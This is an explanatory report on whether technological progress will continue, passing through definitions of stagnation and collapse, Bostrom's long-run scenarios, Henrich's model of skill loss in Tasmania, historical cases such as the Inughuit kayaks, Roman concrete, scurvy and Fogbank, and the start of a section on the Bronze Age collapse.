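# Will technological progress continue? How to judge the case for advance, stagnation and decline

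## What would count as stagnation, decline or collapse

Technological progress is growth in what human societies know how to do and are able to do. It has continued throughout recorded history, with long pauses and some reversals, but most of it is recent. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), an account of the economics prize shared by Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, puts the turning point at the Industrial Revolution, a little more than two centuries ago. Before then, living standards hardly changed from one generation to the next, and any growth a discovery set off eventually stopped.

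Nobody knows whether the growth since then will last. Forecasts range from a return to stagnation to a sudden jump to superhuman intelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Forecasters disagree partly about facts and partly about what words mean. "Stagnation" can mean that inventors produce fewer new ideas, that incomes grow more slowly, or that a society lives in much the same way for four hundred years, and evidence for one of these may be poor evidence for another. This report uses "progress" without the praise the word usually implies, so a society that learns to make nerve gas has progressed whether or not anyone is better off.

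### What a society knows, uses and produces

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines technology as the sum of useful information that people can pass on through culture. This includes language, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping. Under this definition, a tractor is physical capital, and the technology is the information needed to make it. A war that destroys every factory in a country therefore leaves its technology intact if enough people still know how to rebuild them. A country full of imported machines that nobody there can repair has less technology than it appears to have.

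Knowledge, use and output can change independently. Leonardo da Vinci drew helicopters but never built one. In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why. The Nobel Prize account suggests that people might have taken his idea seriously sooner if he had been able to explain it.

Techniques in wide use can also fail to raise incomes. Between 1300 and 1700, people in England and Sweden had heavy ploughs, windmills and, later, the printing press, yet income per person showed almost no lasting growth. Mokyr argues that craftsmen had recipes (prescriptive knowledge) but didn't understand why they worked (propositional knowledge), so one invention seldom led to a series of improvements. Thomas Malthus argued instead that when food became more plentiful, more children survived and the larger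 population ate the extra food, as Bostrom (2009) recounts in a chapter for *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*. If Malthus was right about a given period, technology could have improved while incomes stayed flat, because the gains supported more people rather than raising income per person.

Economists usually track technology through total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A common version writes output as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and A is total factor productivity. Nobody observes A directly. Economists work out its growth by subtraction:

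growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

Suppose that output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and that α is one third. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.67, which leaves about 1.33 points for total factor productivity. This remainder includes the effects of better techniques and organisation, as well as any errors in the other figures. It often falls in a recession because machines stand idle, even though no technical knowledge has been lost.

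Output is also an imperfect guide to technological progress. Mokyr (2023), in *Economic Progress and its Discontents*, argues that measured productivity growth is too high where an innovation caused harm that nobody paid for at the time, as asbestos and leaded petrol did. He would even subtract some dental work from the national accounts, because cheap sugar made so much of it necessary. Measured growth is too low where services are free or nearly free. In an interview recalled by DLN News (2025), Mokyr gave music streaming as an example of an innovation whose value economists struggle to measure. These errors matter less over two centuries, when incomes have multiplied many times, than over two decades, when the dispute may be about half a percentage point of growth a year.

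### Five ways for progress to falter

The table gives the five outcomes that a judge of the question has to keep apart.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Capability still grows, but at a falling rate | Economic growth has fallen in recent decades despite promising new technology |
| Plateau | Capability stays at about the same level for a long time | Incomes in England and Sweden from 1300 to 1700 (a plateau in output; inventions went on) |
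| Loss of technique | A society can no longer do something it once did | Greeks stopped writing after the Bronze Age palaces fell, and took it up again centuries later with a new alphabet |
| Collapse | A society's population, organisation and capability fall fast and far | The end of Roman rule in western Europe |
| Degeneration | People or institutions lastingly become less able to produce and maintain knowledge | No agreed case; scholars in the seventeenth century argued over whether human thought had declined since antiquity |

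A society usually loses some techniques when it collapses, but a healthy society can also lose techniques, such as those it no longer needs. Degeneration is easy to confuse with a slowdown because both result in fewer new ideas, but they have different causes. Growth can slow even when researchers are as able as ever, if the remaining discoveries are harder to make.

A slowdown can be the early part of a plateau, but growth can also slow without ever stopping. Suppose capability in two hypothetical economies grows by 2% a year at the start. In the first, the growth rate halves every 50 years. In the second, capability rises each year by the same absolute amount, 2% of its starting level, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total rises. After 50 years, both grow at 1% a year and stand at about twice their starting level. After a century, the first stands at 2.95 times its starting level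 and the second at 3 times, so even perfect data on levels over that century would barely distinguish them. Yet the first can never pass 4.2 times its starting level, while the second reaches 21 times after a thousand years and keeps growing.

### Four families of futures

Bostrom sorts the long-run possibilities for humanity into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, worldwide civilisation falls, recovers and falls again without end. In a plateau, capability levels off, either near where it is now or after a further rise, before it has fundamentally changed the human condition. In posthumanity, the human condition does change fundamentally, and any one of several changes is enough, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. Humanity might reach posthumanity by slow growth over a very long time or in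 one abrupt burst.

Slowdown and loss of technique are reasonably left out of this scheme, since either could happen on the way to any of the four. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) rearranged the families around a fixed endpoint, "technological maturity", meaning capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. Permanent stagnation then means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it never recovers from a collapse, keeps collapsing, or sees progress flatten out. This definition takes no account of time. A civilisation that needed fifty thousand years to reach maturity would not count as stagnant, although the people living through most of those years might well call it stagnant.

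Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, divide the future differently, into status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. They concede that "status quo" is a fuzzy term. It could mean that civilisation stays as it is, that it keeps changing at the same rate, or that its rate of change keeps changing as it does now. These readings lead to very different futures. An economy that grew by 2% a year for a thousand years would end up about 400 million times its original size, so anyone who expects present trends to continue for that long is predicting a world very unlike today's.

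### The condition that efforts do not cease

Bostrom also gives a general reason to expect capability to keep rising, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide. By "possible" he means consistent with physical law and with the materials available.

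He illustrates this by comparing all obtainable capabilities to a large but finite box, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where people pour the sand determines which piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box eventually fills. So funding decisions and accidents of history affect when and in what order capabilities arrive much more than whether they arrive.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that no amount of effort would reach it, or people might never develop some feasible technology even though research in general continued. The conjecture also gives no dates, and it concerns only what people will be able to do, which they may choose not to do.

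Someone can accept all of this and still expect stagnation, by denying the condition that research continues. Most of the argument about the future of technology should be about that condition, and the five outcomes affect it very differently. It still holds after a slowdown, the loss of a technique or the collapse of one region, as long as people elsewhere carry on. It fails only if research stops nearly everywhere and never resumes. A worldwide collapse without recovery would cause that, as would a permanent worldwide decision to halt development or a degeneration so deep that nobody could do research any more.

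The word "effectively" matters in the conjecture because research can end progress by fading away as well as by stopping. If each generation puts in half the effort of the one before, effort never reaches zero, but the total over all future time is only twice what the first generation put in, which is too little sand to fill a big enough box. To tell whether research is fading, one needs figures on how much effort goes into it and what that effort yields. The sand analogy also assumes that societies keep the techniques they invent. If they forget techniques as fast as they invent them, or if every recovery from a collapse has to start again from the bottom, the box may never fill, however long research continues.

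### How people came to expect progress

The expectation that technology will keep improving is fairly new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato and Aristotle took a cyclical view of human affairs, in which some things develop of their own accord but disaster and decline inevitably follow. Historians disagree about how typical this view was in antiquity. In *The Idea of Progress*, Nisbet calls it a widespread misconception that the idea of progress is distinctly modern and was largely unknown to the Greeks and Romans.

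The modern version took shape during a dispute over whether human thought had degenerated from its height in classical antiquity. Writers in France and England argued about this for about a century after Francis Bacon died in 1626, according to the encyclopedia article *Progress, Idea of*. The French writer Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle took the side of the moderns. In a 1688 pamphlet, he claimed that progress in the arts and sciences was open-ended and necessary, and that it followed its own laws whatever particular thinkers did. In Mokyr's retelling, he predicted that his own generation would one day be the ancients and that posterity would rightly outdo them. Fontenelle's claim is bolder than Bostrom's because it is unconditional.

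A century later the Marquis de Condorcet wrote the *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while in hiding during the French Revolution. It appeared in 1795, after his death. According to Salmon's *Turgot and Condorcet*, he and his older contemporary Turgot knew that the past contained reversals but still expected continual progress. In the nineteenth century this outlook spread from intellectuals to the public, though theories of hereditary degeneration developed during the same period.

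Bostrom summarises how the economist Robert Heilbroner divided the history of attitudes to the future into three phases. Through all of prehistory and most of history, people with few exceptions expected material conditions to stay the same. From about the start of the eighteenth century until the second half of the twentieth, people in the industrialised world expected science to master nature, and the future looked inviting. In the third phase, which is mostly post-war and overlaps with the second, people have seen the future as promising but also disruptive and dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the loss of faith in progress with world wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage.

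None of this is much evidence about what technology will do. People in Heilbroner's long first phase were wrong about the direction of things, but they had no good way to know. If capability grew by 0.05% a year (an invented figure), it would rise by about 1.5% in a 30-year generation, which nobody would notice. Over a thousand years it would rise by about 65%, but only someone with records or excavations from the start and end of that period could detect it. Bostrom makes the related point that people living in the upward half of a cycle would also see a long and steady rise.

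### One region or the world, decades or millennia

Whether an episode counts as decline depends on how much of the world is in view. Every collapse in the historical record has been local in Bostrom's sense, meaning that other advanced societies survived and could continue from where the failed one left off. The fall of the western Roman Empire was a collapse for someone in fifth-century Gaul but a regional setback for humanity. Bostrom notes that even the two world wars and the Spanish flu scarcely register on a graph of world population. This record is less reassuring than it seems, because a closely connected world may be open to failures that earlier, more separate societies could not have shared.

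The length of time in view matters just as much. Caprettini (2025) writes in *Nobel Prize in Economics* that societies had short bursts of growth before 1800, but war, epidemics and natural disasters wiped out the gains within a few generations. An observer in the middle of such a burst would have reported progress, even though the millennium as a whole was stagnant. A careful forecaster in England in 1700, with four centuries of nearly flat incomes to go on, would have predicted more of the same and been badly wrong. Since then, growth has been normal for only about half as long as incomes had been flat.

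Forecasting "no great change" is modest for the next thirty years, but the middle positions become much harder to defend over very long horizons. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each year there is a 0.1% chance that civilisation permanently rises above or falls below its present band of capability. The chance that it is still inside the band is about 90% after a century, 37% after a thousand years and less than one in 20,000 after ten thousand. This assumes that the yearly chance stays roughly constant. A world government stable enough to block all change could bring it close to zero, which is why Bostrom thinks a plateau is somewhat more likely to last than an endless series of collapses.

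It makes sense to look at what has already happened before considering what might. Cases of lost techniques come first because they show how knowledge fails to pass from one generation to the next. The record of collapses and long plateaus then shows how far whole societies have fallen or stalled. We can then extrapolate long-run growth figures, cautiously, and compare them with what is known about the supply of researchers, how much their work produces, and the claim that human ability is declining. We need this evidence before we can estimate the chance of a worldwide collapse, ask whether AI lifts the limits on research, or weigh the argument that stagnation is a simpler prediction than sudden superhuman intelligence.

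## Finding out how techniques have been lost

In 1912 the British anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers published *The Disappearance of Useful Arts*, a paper about Pacific islanders who had stopped making canoes, pottery or bows and arrows. The loss of canoes is the hardest to explain, since people on small islands have obvious uses for a boat. The Torres Islanders, at the northern end of Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, yet Rivers found them with bamboo catamarans that were useless for fishing and too flimsy for travel beyond the island group. On the neighbouring Banks Islands, people went without canoes for a time because nobody could make them. By the mid-nineteenth century those on the largest island were relearning the craft, though their boats were still cruder than the old ones. The people of Mangareva, far to the east, went from voyaging canoes to rafts.

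Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, notes that none of these islands lacked raw materials, though he concedes that Rivers's evidence is too thin to settle the cause. Rivers's own explanation was that on many islands only a few specialists made canoes, with rites that other people could not perform, so a few deaths could end the craft even where everyone had seen canoes being built.

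A working technique can disappear when too few people practice it. Isolation makes this worse, because nobody nearby can teach the skill again. Much of the skill may be tacit knowledge, which people pass on by practice and cannot recover from written instructions alone. A technique can also disappear when the supply of a material fails, or when people stop wanting the product and nobody bothers to learn how to make it. Most real cases mix these causes, so anyone assessing a case has to work out how much each one contributed.

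### The kayaks of northwest Greenland

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, descend from hunters who brought kayaks, dog sledges and whaling gear to northwest Greenland in the thirteenth century. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018) write in *Introducing the North Water* that they lost touch with the rest of the world between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. When ships from the south arrived in 1817 and 1818, the Inughuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They hunted sea animals only from the ice, and in spring they had to catch enough to last the summer.

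The techniques came back with about sixteen people from Baffin Island. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had fled north after two killings and joined the Inughuit in the early 1860s, as Jeppesen, Appelt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Living in an oasis*. A visitor around then counted only a hundred Inughuit. In 1903 one of the immigrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that his group had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks and hunt from them, shoot reindeer with bows, spear salmon and build snow houses with long entrance tunnels. The immigrants adopted the Inughuit sledge because it was better than their own.

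According to a popular account, the techniques were lost when an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make these things. That date is too late if the kayaks had already gone by 1818. *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region* (LeMoine and Darwent, 2016) also places the loss before European contact. An earlier epidemic could still be the cause. *The Morris Bay Kayak* (Walls, Knudsen and Larsen, 2016) argues from radiocarbon dates on one surviving kayak that people in the region used such boats until shortly before the colonial period, so kayaking may have ended only a little before 1818.

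A shortage of wood may also have contributed to the loss. Hastrup, Andersen and colleagues (2018), in *Life around the North Water ecosystem*, describe a population that shrank during the Little Ice Age, perhaps almost to extinction, and stopped building kayaks and other things that required wood. Driftwood seldom reaches that coast. By the 1860s foreign ships had begun to bring timber, so wood was easier to get when the immigrants gave their lessons.

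A shortage of wood cannot explain why the snow houses lacked entrance tunnels, however. A tunnel needs only snow and keeps the house warmer, so people who went without one had probably forgotten how to build it, or had never learned. The immigrant was recalling his own people's contribution forty years later, but other evidence supports his account. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, who wintered with the Inughuit in the 1850s and early 1860s, reported that Inughuit snow houses lacked the long entrances common among other Inuit. Inughuit kayaks from around 1900 also resembled the broad Baffin Island type more than the slim West Greenland type.

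### Henrich's model of Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes. Some of this gap came from loss. At the archaeological site of Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Fish had earlier supplied perhaps a fifth of the meat that Tasmanians ate, but fish bones vanish from the record about 3,800 years ago, and bone tools follow about 3,500 years ago.

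Henrich explains the losses without assuming that anyone became less intelligent. He imagines N learners who differ in some skill and all try to copy the most skilled person among them. Most fall short, typically by α, and β measures how widely their results vary. Because results vary, a lucky error or a good experiment occasionally makes a learner better than the teacher, and the next generation then copies that learner.

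For the scatter he uses a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that suits extreme values. Its mean lies 0.577β above its peak (0.577 is Euler's constant, rounded). If the present generation's skill peaks at a, then:

average skill now = a + 0.577β

expected skill of the best of N people = a + β(0.577 + ln N)

The learners' results peak α below the best person's skill, so their average is that person's skill − α + 0.577β. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives Henrich's central result:

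change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss in copying and the second is the gain from having more people to choose from. Setting the change to zero gives the critical population, below which the skill decays:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Henrich puts the Tasmanian pool at about 800 learners. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, assumes that men and women learned different work, and leaves out children and the old. The table compares this with an invented figure of 5,000 for the pool before the sea rose.

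| α/β | Critical population | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (easier skill) | about 616 | +2.09β | +0.26β |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +1.09β | −0.74β |
| 9 (harder skill) | about 4,550 | +0.09β | −1.74β |

With 5,000 learners all three skills improve, but with 800 only the easiest does. This fits Tasmania, where stone tools became smaller and finer while bone tools disappeared. The model also explains why a useful skill might stay lost for thousands of years. People may reinvent the fish-hook repeatedly, but their pupils copy it badly, and there are too few pupils for one to do better than the inventor.

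The rival idea of cultural drift does not easily explain that last point. In a small group, a skill can die out by chance, as when the few people who know it have no pupils. But chance should remove simple skills as well as complex ones, and later inventors should be able to bring them back.

Nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian tool, which is the weak point of Henrich's model. He hoped that experimental archaeologists would do so. Without measurements, one can explain almost any loss by choosing a ratio to fit it. In the formula, a skill also declines for ever once N is too small. In Henrich's verbal account, people settle on simpler tools instead, which requires α to shrink as the skill becomes easier to copy.

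### Did Tasmanians lose these skills or give them up?

Some archaeologists think Tasmanians had good reasons to abandon some techniques. Grease and ochre may have kept out the cold better than clothing, and hunting seals and mutton birds may have been a better use of time than fishing. Bassett doubts that Tasmanians ever fished, and suggests that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that seal bones continue through the later layers while fish bones do not, and that his argument would hold even if Tasmanians had never fished.

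His better reply is a comparison with Tierra del Fuego, which lies ten degrees further south and has a similar maritime climate. People there hunted much the same animals, but they fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed fur capes and made bone-tipped arrows, which took fourteen steps and seven tools. If the climate made such things useless in Tasmania, they should have been useless in Tierra del Fuego too. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north, as the model requires.

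Tasmanians may not have stopped fishing simply because they forgot how. When Europeans offered them fish, they refused it with disgust, although they readily accepted other gifts. This disgust might explain why they gave up fishing, but it might equally have developed during 3,800 years without fish.

The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the toolkit was adequate for the life Tasmanians led. He compared hunter-gatherer groups and found that the complexity of their tools depended on their environment and way of life, and that population size explained little. Henrich answered that Read had misunderstood the model and used the wrong populations. N, the population size in the model, is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be far larger than one ethnic group.

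In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues extended the criticism to other explanations of the archaeological record based on population size. They argued that the models rest on doubtful assumptions about who copies whom, and that the evidence linking population to toolkits is inconsistent. Henrich and his co-authors replied that the critics had ignored findings that connect population size to rates of innovation and to the complexity of languages.

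Who copies whom matters more than Henrich allows. Some studies of small societies find that parents pass on 70 to 80% of craft skills, while others find that parents hardly matter. To allow for this, he has learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents the rest, and he concludes that the critical population stays the same. But in this version of his formula, children lose no skill when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as when they copy the best person, and the rest of the model stays the same, the change in average skill becomes −α + β(0.577 + p ln N). With α/β at 7 and p at one half, the critical population rises from 616 to about 380,000. Few hunter-gatherer societies could have kept such a skill, so either parents teach with much less loss than this or real skills are easier to copy than in this example.

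### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike archaeologists, can control the number of learners. In *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity*, Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net. In each round they chose which to make, and they could learn from others in their group. In larger groups, knowledge deteriorated less, players improved on it more often, and both techniques were more likely to stay in use.

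Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity*, ran two experiments with chains of ten laboratory "generations", in which each learner could study the work of either one predecessor or five. In one experiment, beginners reproduced a picture with image-editing software. Performance improved over the generations when learners had five predecessors, but not when they had one. The other experiment began with people trained to tie a set of knots. Later generations lost the skill in both conditions, but faster with one predecessor. In the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five predecessors outperformed everyone with one.

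Under Henrich's formula, the change in average skill rises by β ln 5, or about 1.6β, whether a group goes from one teacher to five or from 800 learners to 4,000. The experiments support the formula for small groups, where a learner can compare all the teachers. No learner could compare 4,000 toolmakers, so the model applies to Tasmania only if the best techniques spread from camp to camp through people who recognised them as the best. The mechanism is real and is a reasonable explanation of the Tasmanian record, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the cause.

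### Losses in societies with books and factories

Writing probably makes loss rarer, but literate societies have lost techniques too. In 1901 divers brought up fragments of a bronze device from a shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera. Its makers, working in the second or first century BC, used at least thirty gears to show the positions of the Sun and Moon and predict eclipses. No other gearing as complex survives from before the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe. A few workshops may have held most of the skill, and few customers can have wanted such an expensive object. The tradition did not disappear completely, since a Byzantine sundial from around AD 500 has a simpler geared calendar and the scholar al-Biruni described a similar mechanism about five hundred years later.

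A technique can fall out of use even when its recipe survives in writing, as happened with Roman concrete. Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that set even under water. Vitruvius described the ingredients in the first century BC, and medieval scribes kept copying his book. But after the western empire fell, few people could pay for harbours and vast domes, so demand collapsed, along with the organisation behind the technique. The ash remained in use in parts of Italy, and in the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton imported some for the Eddystone lighthouse. His experiments with lime helped lead to modern cement.

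The written account of Roman concrete left out some of the method. *Hot Mixing* (Seymour, Maragh and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that Roman builders mixed in quicklime, which heats up violently with water and leaves small lumps of lime in the concrete. When a crack lets water in, the lumps dissolve and the lime can seal the crack. Vitruvius describes lime that has already reacted with water, so a builder who followed his text closely might have missed this technique.

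The Royal Navy lost its cure for scurvy while still issuing citrus juice, because it changed the fruit without knowing that the difference mattered. James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors in 1747, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The navy adopted lemon juice in 1795, and scurvy became rare in the fleet. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and processing destroyed much of that. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop. When scurvy broke out on the British Arctic expedition of 1875, doctors began to doubt that citrus juice had ever worked, and some blamed tainted meat for the disease instead.

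Mokyr's distinction between having a recipe and understanding why it works fits this case well. Naval doctors could not test a batch of juice for a substance nobody had identified. The cure became secure only after two Norwegian researchers gave guinea pigs scurvy in 1907 and chemists identified vitamin C around 1932.

The United States lost the technique for making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, within a single working lifetime. A plant in Tennessee made the material from 1975 to 1989. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish one of the warheads that used it, the W76, and needed more. The US Government Accountability Office (2009) reported in *Nuclear Weapons* that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the technique cost $69 million and delayed the programme by at least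 a year.

Even if the original workers had recorded everything they knew, the records would have been incomplete. *Fogbank* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2009) explains that the new batches went wrong because modern workers had purified an ingredient too well. The original process depended on an impurity, but the people who ran it had never known this, so they could not have written it down or taught it to an apprentice.

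Fogbank shows why a large population protects techniques less than it seems to. In Henrich's model, N is the number of people who learn a particular skill from one another. If thirty people know how to make a material (an invented figure), then 0.577 + ln 30 is about 4, and the skill decays if α/β is higher than that. A country of 300 million can therefore have fewer people learning a narrow trade than Tasmania had learning to make spears. Manuals, instruments and standard parts lower α, so the comparison exaggerates the danger for anything that people can measure and write down. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* makes the general case with a model in which dividing into specialised guilds can support a more complex culture but leaves it more vulnerable to loss. It suggests that the Norse colony in Greenland, with several thousand people at most, may have been too small to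 sustain its specialists after contact with Europe faded.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, even though the physics is in textbooks. They interviewed American weapons designers, who said their work depended heavily on judgement. Computer models of an explosion omit or simplify some of the physics, so designers had to learn from experience which results to trust and how far a new design could safely depart from a tested one. If testing and design stopped for a generation, the people with that judgement would retire, and successors who had only the documents would have to develop much of it again.

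Some historical evidence supports this. The spy Klaus Fuchs passed details of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which did not test a copy until 1949. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos during the war did not test their own bomb until 1952. But both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of the delays.

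The best evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment, an American exercise of the 1960s. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. In less than three years they produced a design that experts judged workable, though they never had to build it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that reinventing the weapons would be easier than inventing them, because everyone would know they could be built. Their argument therefore supports a partial uninvention, in which a state that wanted the weapons again would face years of work. The argument is stronger for more refined weapons, since crude designs demand less judgement. Uninvention also requires every country with the skill to stop practising it, because one that carried on could teach the others.

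### Two ways to miscount a loss

A technique that people replaced with a better one can look like a lost technique. At Bass Point in southern Australia, people never stopped fishing, but they probably changed from spears to shell fish-hooks. An archaeologist who counted only spear points would see a decline and might report that fishing had died out. Similarly, very few people today can knap a good flint blade or calculate quickly with a slide rule, but the ability to cut and to calculate has improved. Anyone judging whether a technique was lost should therefore compare what people could do before and after, and treat their tools as evidence of that ability.

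How people respond when someone shows them the old technique again also helps explain why it was lost. The Inughuit took up the kayak and the bow when they had teachers, so they had evidently not been rejecting these tools. If people see a technique demonstrated, have the materials for it and still don't use it, they have more likely found a substitute or lost interest.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a technique was lost because no objects made with it have been found. Wood and skin rot, and people melt down old bronze, which may be why the Antikythera mechanism is the only surviving device of its kind. Suppose that any site where people made bone tools has a 5% chance of preserving one that archaeologists can find (an invented figure). Even if people made bone tools at every site, there would be about a 36% chance of finding none at twenty sites, and less than a 1% chance of finding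 none at a hundred. This assumes that the sites are independent, which they are not if acid soil destroys bone across a whole region. The evidence that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools is stronger than most because other kinds of bone survive in the same layers and no European visitor recorded a bone tool in use.

### How often techniques came back

Nobody has compiled a census of lost techniques, so no reliable recovery rate exists. People have fully or partly recovered six of the nine techniques in the table.

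| Technique | Regained? | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Torres Islands canoes | Not by the time of Rivers's fieldwork | None |
| Mangareva voyaging canoes | Not in Rivers's account | None |
| Tasmanian bone tools | Not in about 3,500 years before Europeans came | None |
| Banks Islands canoes | Partly | Gradual relearning, with cruder results |
| Inughuit kayaks and bows | Yes, after more than 40 years | Teaching by immigrants who had kept the skill |
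| Complex gearing | Yes, after more than a thousand years | Clockmakers, perhaps helped by a surviving tradition of simpler gears |
| Roman underwater concrete | Yes, with different materials | Experiment, helped by old texts and surviving use of the ash |
| Cure for scurvy | Yes, after about half a century | Laboratory science |
| Fogbank | Yes, within about two decades of the plant's closure | Surviving records and new experiments |

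The true rate of recovery is probably lower than the two in three found in this sample. People learn of a lost technique only if some trace of it survives, such as an object, a text or a neighbour who remembered it, and the same traces make the technique easier to revive.

The three failures happened on islands whose people had little or no contact with anyone who still had the skill. The Inughuit were in the same position until sixteen strangers arrived. In the literate cases, people recovered the technique using texts, samples or better science, although it sometimes took centuries. After a worldwide disaster, survivors might have no neighbours to teach them and have to rely on whatever texts and objects remained. Recovering a technique could then be even harder than it was with Fogbank, when the engineers had samples of the original material, some of the records and a government willing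 to pay.

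## Reading the record of collapses and long plateaus

A technique such as canoe-building can disappear while the rest of a society carries on. When a whole society fails, many techniques are at risk at once, and it is harder to tell how much people lost, for how long, and whether anyone elsewhere could still use the lost techniques. Scholars have unusually good evidence on the end of the Bronze Age palaces in Greece, the decline of the western Roman Empire, and the long plateau in China after the Song dynasty.

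### Depth, extent and duration

The depth of a reversal is the fall from the peak to the low point, as a share of the peak. Its extent is the share of the world's people who lived through it. Its duration is the time from the end of the peak until people regain the old level.

Suppose 12% of the world's people live in a region that loses half its capability, while everyone else's stays the same (invented figures). The world average falls by 6%, but the best technique available anywhere does not change. The average matters more for how people live, but whether humanity can still do something depends more on the best available technique, which a regional collapse may not affect.

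A historian who measures a collapse by written documents will date and size it differently from one who uses iron tools or the height of skeletons. The baseline matters too, because measuring from an exceptional peak makes any later fall look deeper and any recovery slower.

### The end of the Bronze Age palaces

In the thirteenth century BC, palaces ran much of the economy of southern Greece. Their officials collected wool, oil and grain, and issued bronze to smiths who owed finished goods in return. They kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script of about 90 signs for syllables and many more for goods. Nearly all the surviving tablets are lists and accounts, and scholars have identified the handwriting of only about thirty scribes at the palace of Pylos. Around 1200 BC, fire destroyed most of the palaces within a few decades, and people in Greece stopped writing. Only a small group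 of scribes employed by the palaces had used Linear B, so nobody else had a reason to preserve it.

Greeks began writing again between about 775 and 750 BC, using an alphabet they adapted from the Phoenicians, a trading people on the coast of what is now Lebanon. By this indicator the loss was total and lasted more than four centuries, but it affected a small area. Egyptians, Assyrians and Babylonians wrote throughout, as did people on Cyprus, where a bronze spit from about 1000 BC bears a Greek name in a local script. The alphabet was also easier to learn than the script it replaced because it had about a quarter as many signs.

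In *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), the archaeologist Eric Cline compares how the region's societies fared. The Phoenician cities and Cyprus did best because they could expand their trade after larger powers fell. Assyria and Babylonia adapted, and Egypt survived as a weaker state. The Hittite empire in Anatolia broke up, though smaller kingdoms in northern Syria carried on some of its traditions. The palace system in Greece never returned. Whether the period looks like a dark age or a boom therefore depends on which society one studies.

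Even Greece kept more than the loss of writing suggests. Its population may have fallen by about half, but that estimate comes from counting settlements, and archaeologists easily miss small villages with plain pottery. Potters kept using the wheel, and smiths learned to work iron. By about 950 BC, people at Lefkandi, on the island of Euboea, had built a hall nearly 50 metres long and buried a man there with goods from the Near East.

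Pollution offers a check that doesn't depend on finding settlements. Smelting lead and silver ore releases lead into the air, and some of it settles in ice, lakes and peat bogs. In *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026) use 19 European peat records to build an index of mining pollution. The index falls only from 58 in the Bronze Age to 51 in the Iron Age, but these averages can't show how severe the collapse was. Their Bronze Age runs from 2200 to 800 BC, so it combines the centuries before the collapse, the collapse itself and most of the Greek dark age.

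Shorter time steps make collapses easier to detect. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* (Longman, Ersek and Veres, 2020) combines 61 lead records in 50-year steps and finds a possible trace of the collapse around 1200 BC, although pollution was low at the time anyway. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) finds that lead from European smelters rose steadily from about 1000 BC, as the Phoenicians moved into the western Mediterranean. Metal production was therefore growing for more than two centuries before Greeks wrote again.

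### Roman smelting in Greenland ice

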